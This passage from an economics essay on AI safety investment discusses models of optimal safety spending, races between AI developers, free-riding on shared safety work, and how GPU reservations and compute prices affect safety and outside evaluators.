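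In Jones's 10 million simulations, the best amount to spend averaged slightly over 8% of GDP. In about a third of them it was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending wouldn't reduce it, and the average over the rest is about 12%. For the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Someone could accept Jones's reasoning about the value of life and still want to spend nothing if they doubted that spending would reduce the risk.

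### When a rival can move first

Cook and Corlouer's reviewer also pointed out that if other donors or AI companies react to a funder's choices, the problem becomes a game. The decision to wait also becomes a game if rivals can react. In the real-options calculation, the monitoring facility had to be worth 2.38 times its cost before the company should build, but that threshold applies when no competitor can take the opportunity while the company waits.

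Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals who can each deploy AGI at a cost of I. With probability π the system is safe and creates a prize of V, of which the slower rival gets a share S. Otherwise both suffer a loss of D, whoever deployed it. Their expected payoffs are

- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), no matter how large the disaster would be.

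As an illustration, suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the loser gets nothing.

| Loss to each rival in a disaster | Prize at which a rival would race | Prize at which the leader breaks even | Prize at which the two together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $12.5 billion | $37.5 billion | $62.5 billion |
| $200 billion | $12.5 billion | $62.5 billion | $112.5 billion |

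With a prize of $30 billion, each rival would deploy even though it expected to lose money. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". It widens as the disaster gets worse, or if each company thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If a company believed its own system had an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's had 75%, the first row's racing threshold would fall from $12.5 billion to $6.25 billion.

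The loss cancels only because Tan assumes that a rival will deploy if the first company doesn't. Tan defends this assumption as describing a race already under way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who modelled the choice before a race begins, found that mutual restraint can be stable if a disaster would cost more than going first would gain. Weeds showed in 2002 that enough uncertainty can make both competitors in a research race hold back. Tan also compares payoffs at a single moment and doesn't value the option to wait, leaving that for later work, so the model doesn't show how much competition would lower the 2.38 threshold.

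Tan's remedies change the payoffs. In the first row of the example, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would raise the racing threshold to $62.5 billion, the level at which the two rivals together break even. A $200 billion liability that fell only on the company that deployed an unsafe system would have the same effect. Tan concedes that nobody could put up enough money to cover a global catastrophe, but a smaller liability would still raise the threshold.

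A race matters to a buyer of safety capacity mainly because a company with rivals may be unwilling to postpone training a dangerous model until its secure site is ready, as a company without rivals could. The company therefore has to order any capacity with a long lead time before the pressure builds.

When firms compete, a commitment can also influence rivals, a benefit that the single-buyer models leave out. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn found that each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms join the race, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. But if one firm can convince the others that it will invest more in safety and move more slowly, they should slow down too. A payment that the firm can't get back is more convincing than a promise. Buying GPUs is a weak signal because the firm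 can switch them to capability research overnight, while a published contract that gives outside evaluators the right to report is harder to reverse.

### Why firms leave shared benefits to others

A company that pays for safety work usually keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose a test suite costs $1 million and would be worth $300,000 to each of five developers. Together they would gain $500,000 after paying for it, but none would buy it alone, and each has a reason to wait and see whether another does. A developer that seems to be waiting out of prudence may therefore be free-riding.

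Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies safety investment in a supply chain with one model provider and several competing firms that build on its model. Safety training by the provider helps every firm, while training by a firm helps only that firm. Accidents cost the firms money, so a safer model is worth more to them, and each firm bargains with the provider over a fee.

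The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because lower accident costs let each one take sales from the others. The provider may invest too little, because it receives only part of the value it creates. When the firms pay by subscription and also do some safety training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that

provider's investment / industry's best level = φ^(1/(1−ρ))

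where φ is the provider's bargaining power, between 0 and 1, and ρ measures how well its training data carries over to the firms' tasks. If both are 0.5, the provider invests a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The firms would gladly pay it to do more, but separate negotiations give them no way to do so together.

The firms also cut their own spending when the provider spends more, so each has a reason to let the provider spend first. In Tsoy's model, these cuts don't reduce total spending. A legal minimum doesn't reduce it either, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise investment without cutting profits but cost public money. Tsoy notes that an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with only one firm, found that weak regulation can backfire.

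Tsoy models everyday errors, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and deliberately excludes catastrophic risk. A catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the supply chain, who pay no fees, so the shortfall in spending is likely to be larger for catastrophic risk. The model also assumes identical firms and perfect enforcement, so the one-quarter figure is an illustration of the incentive, not an estimate for any real provider.

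### When large buyers reserve early

An early commitment that makes sense for one large buyer can raise prices for everyone else. No published model seems to cover GPU hoarding directly, but the basic effect is easy to calculate. Suppose other buyers could rent 10,000 GPUs next year, but a large lab reserves 2,000 of them that it won't use. Rents then rise until the other buyers want 20% fewer GPUs.

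Rents rise more when renters can't easily cut back. They have to rise 25% if a 1% price rise reduces demand by 1%, and 56% if it reduces demand by only 0.5%. Gan cites estimates that short-run demand for AI tokens falls by slightly more than 1% for each 1% rise in price. That suggests the smaller increase, though demand for GPUs may respond differently.

In the worked example, a 25% rise would increase the late price from $3.50 to $4.38. The testing team should still commit to 100,000 hours, but its expected bill would rise by about $79,000. A 56% rise would increase the late price to $5.47, above the $5.00 threshold for committing to 200,000 hours instead. If many small buyers respond this way, their early orders tighten the market further, and a shortage that began with one lab's precautionary buying can sustain itself.

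Reserved capacity can also return to the market, as it did when SpaceX had to find new customers for the H200s that Anthropic had given up. Large advance orders may lower prices later because suppliers can use them to finance new data centres, but neither effect helps an evaluator who needs GPUs this month.

Higher prices don't always make AI development less safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Safety improves with the compute spent on it but gets harder to achieve as performance rises. For identical developers, a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely only if

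θ > α / β

where α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder better performance makes safety. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, doubling the compute spent on each lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by 16%, so expensive compute helps. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises those odds by 19%, so expensive compute hurts.

Jones has suggested a tax on GPUs as a way to pay for safety research. Whether the tax would slow dangerous work more than protective work depends on θ, whose value nobody knows. Outside evaluators would also pay the tax, and they have no capability research to cut, so they would lose testing capacity unless the law exempted them or gave them some of the revenue.

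Discounting compute for one chosen developer has a similar drawback. Jensen and colleagues find that a very large discount makes a disaster extremely unlikely, because the developer no longer has to worry about competitors and can spend freely on safety. But a moderate discount can make a disaster more likely by intensifying the race. Their model has no separate evaluators, and developers can't enter or leave the market, so it can't show whether a shortage would put a small testing firm out of business.
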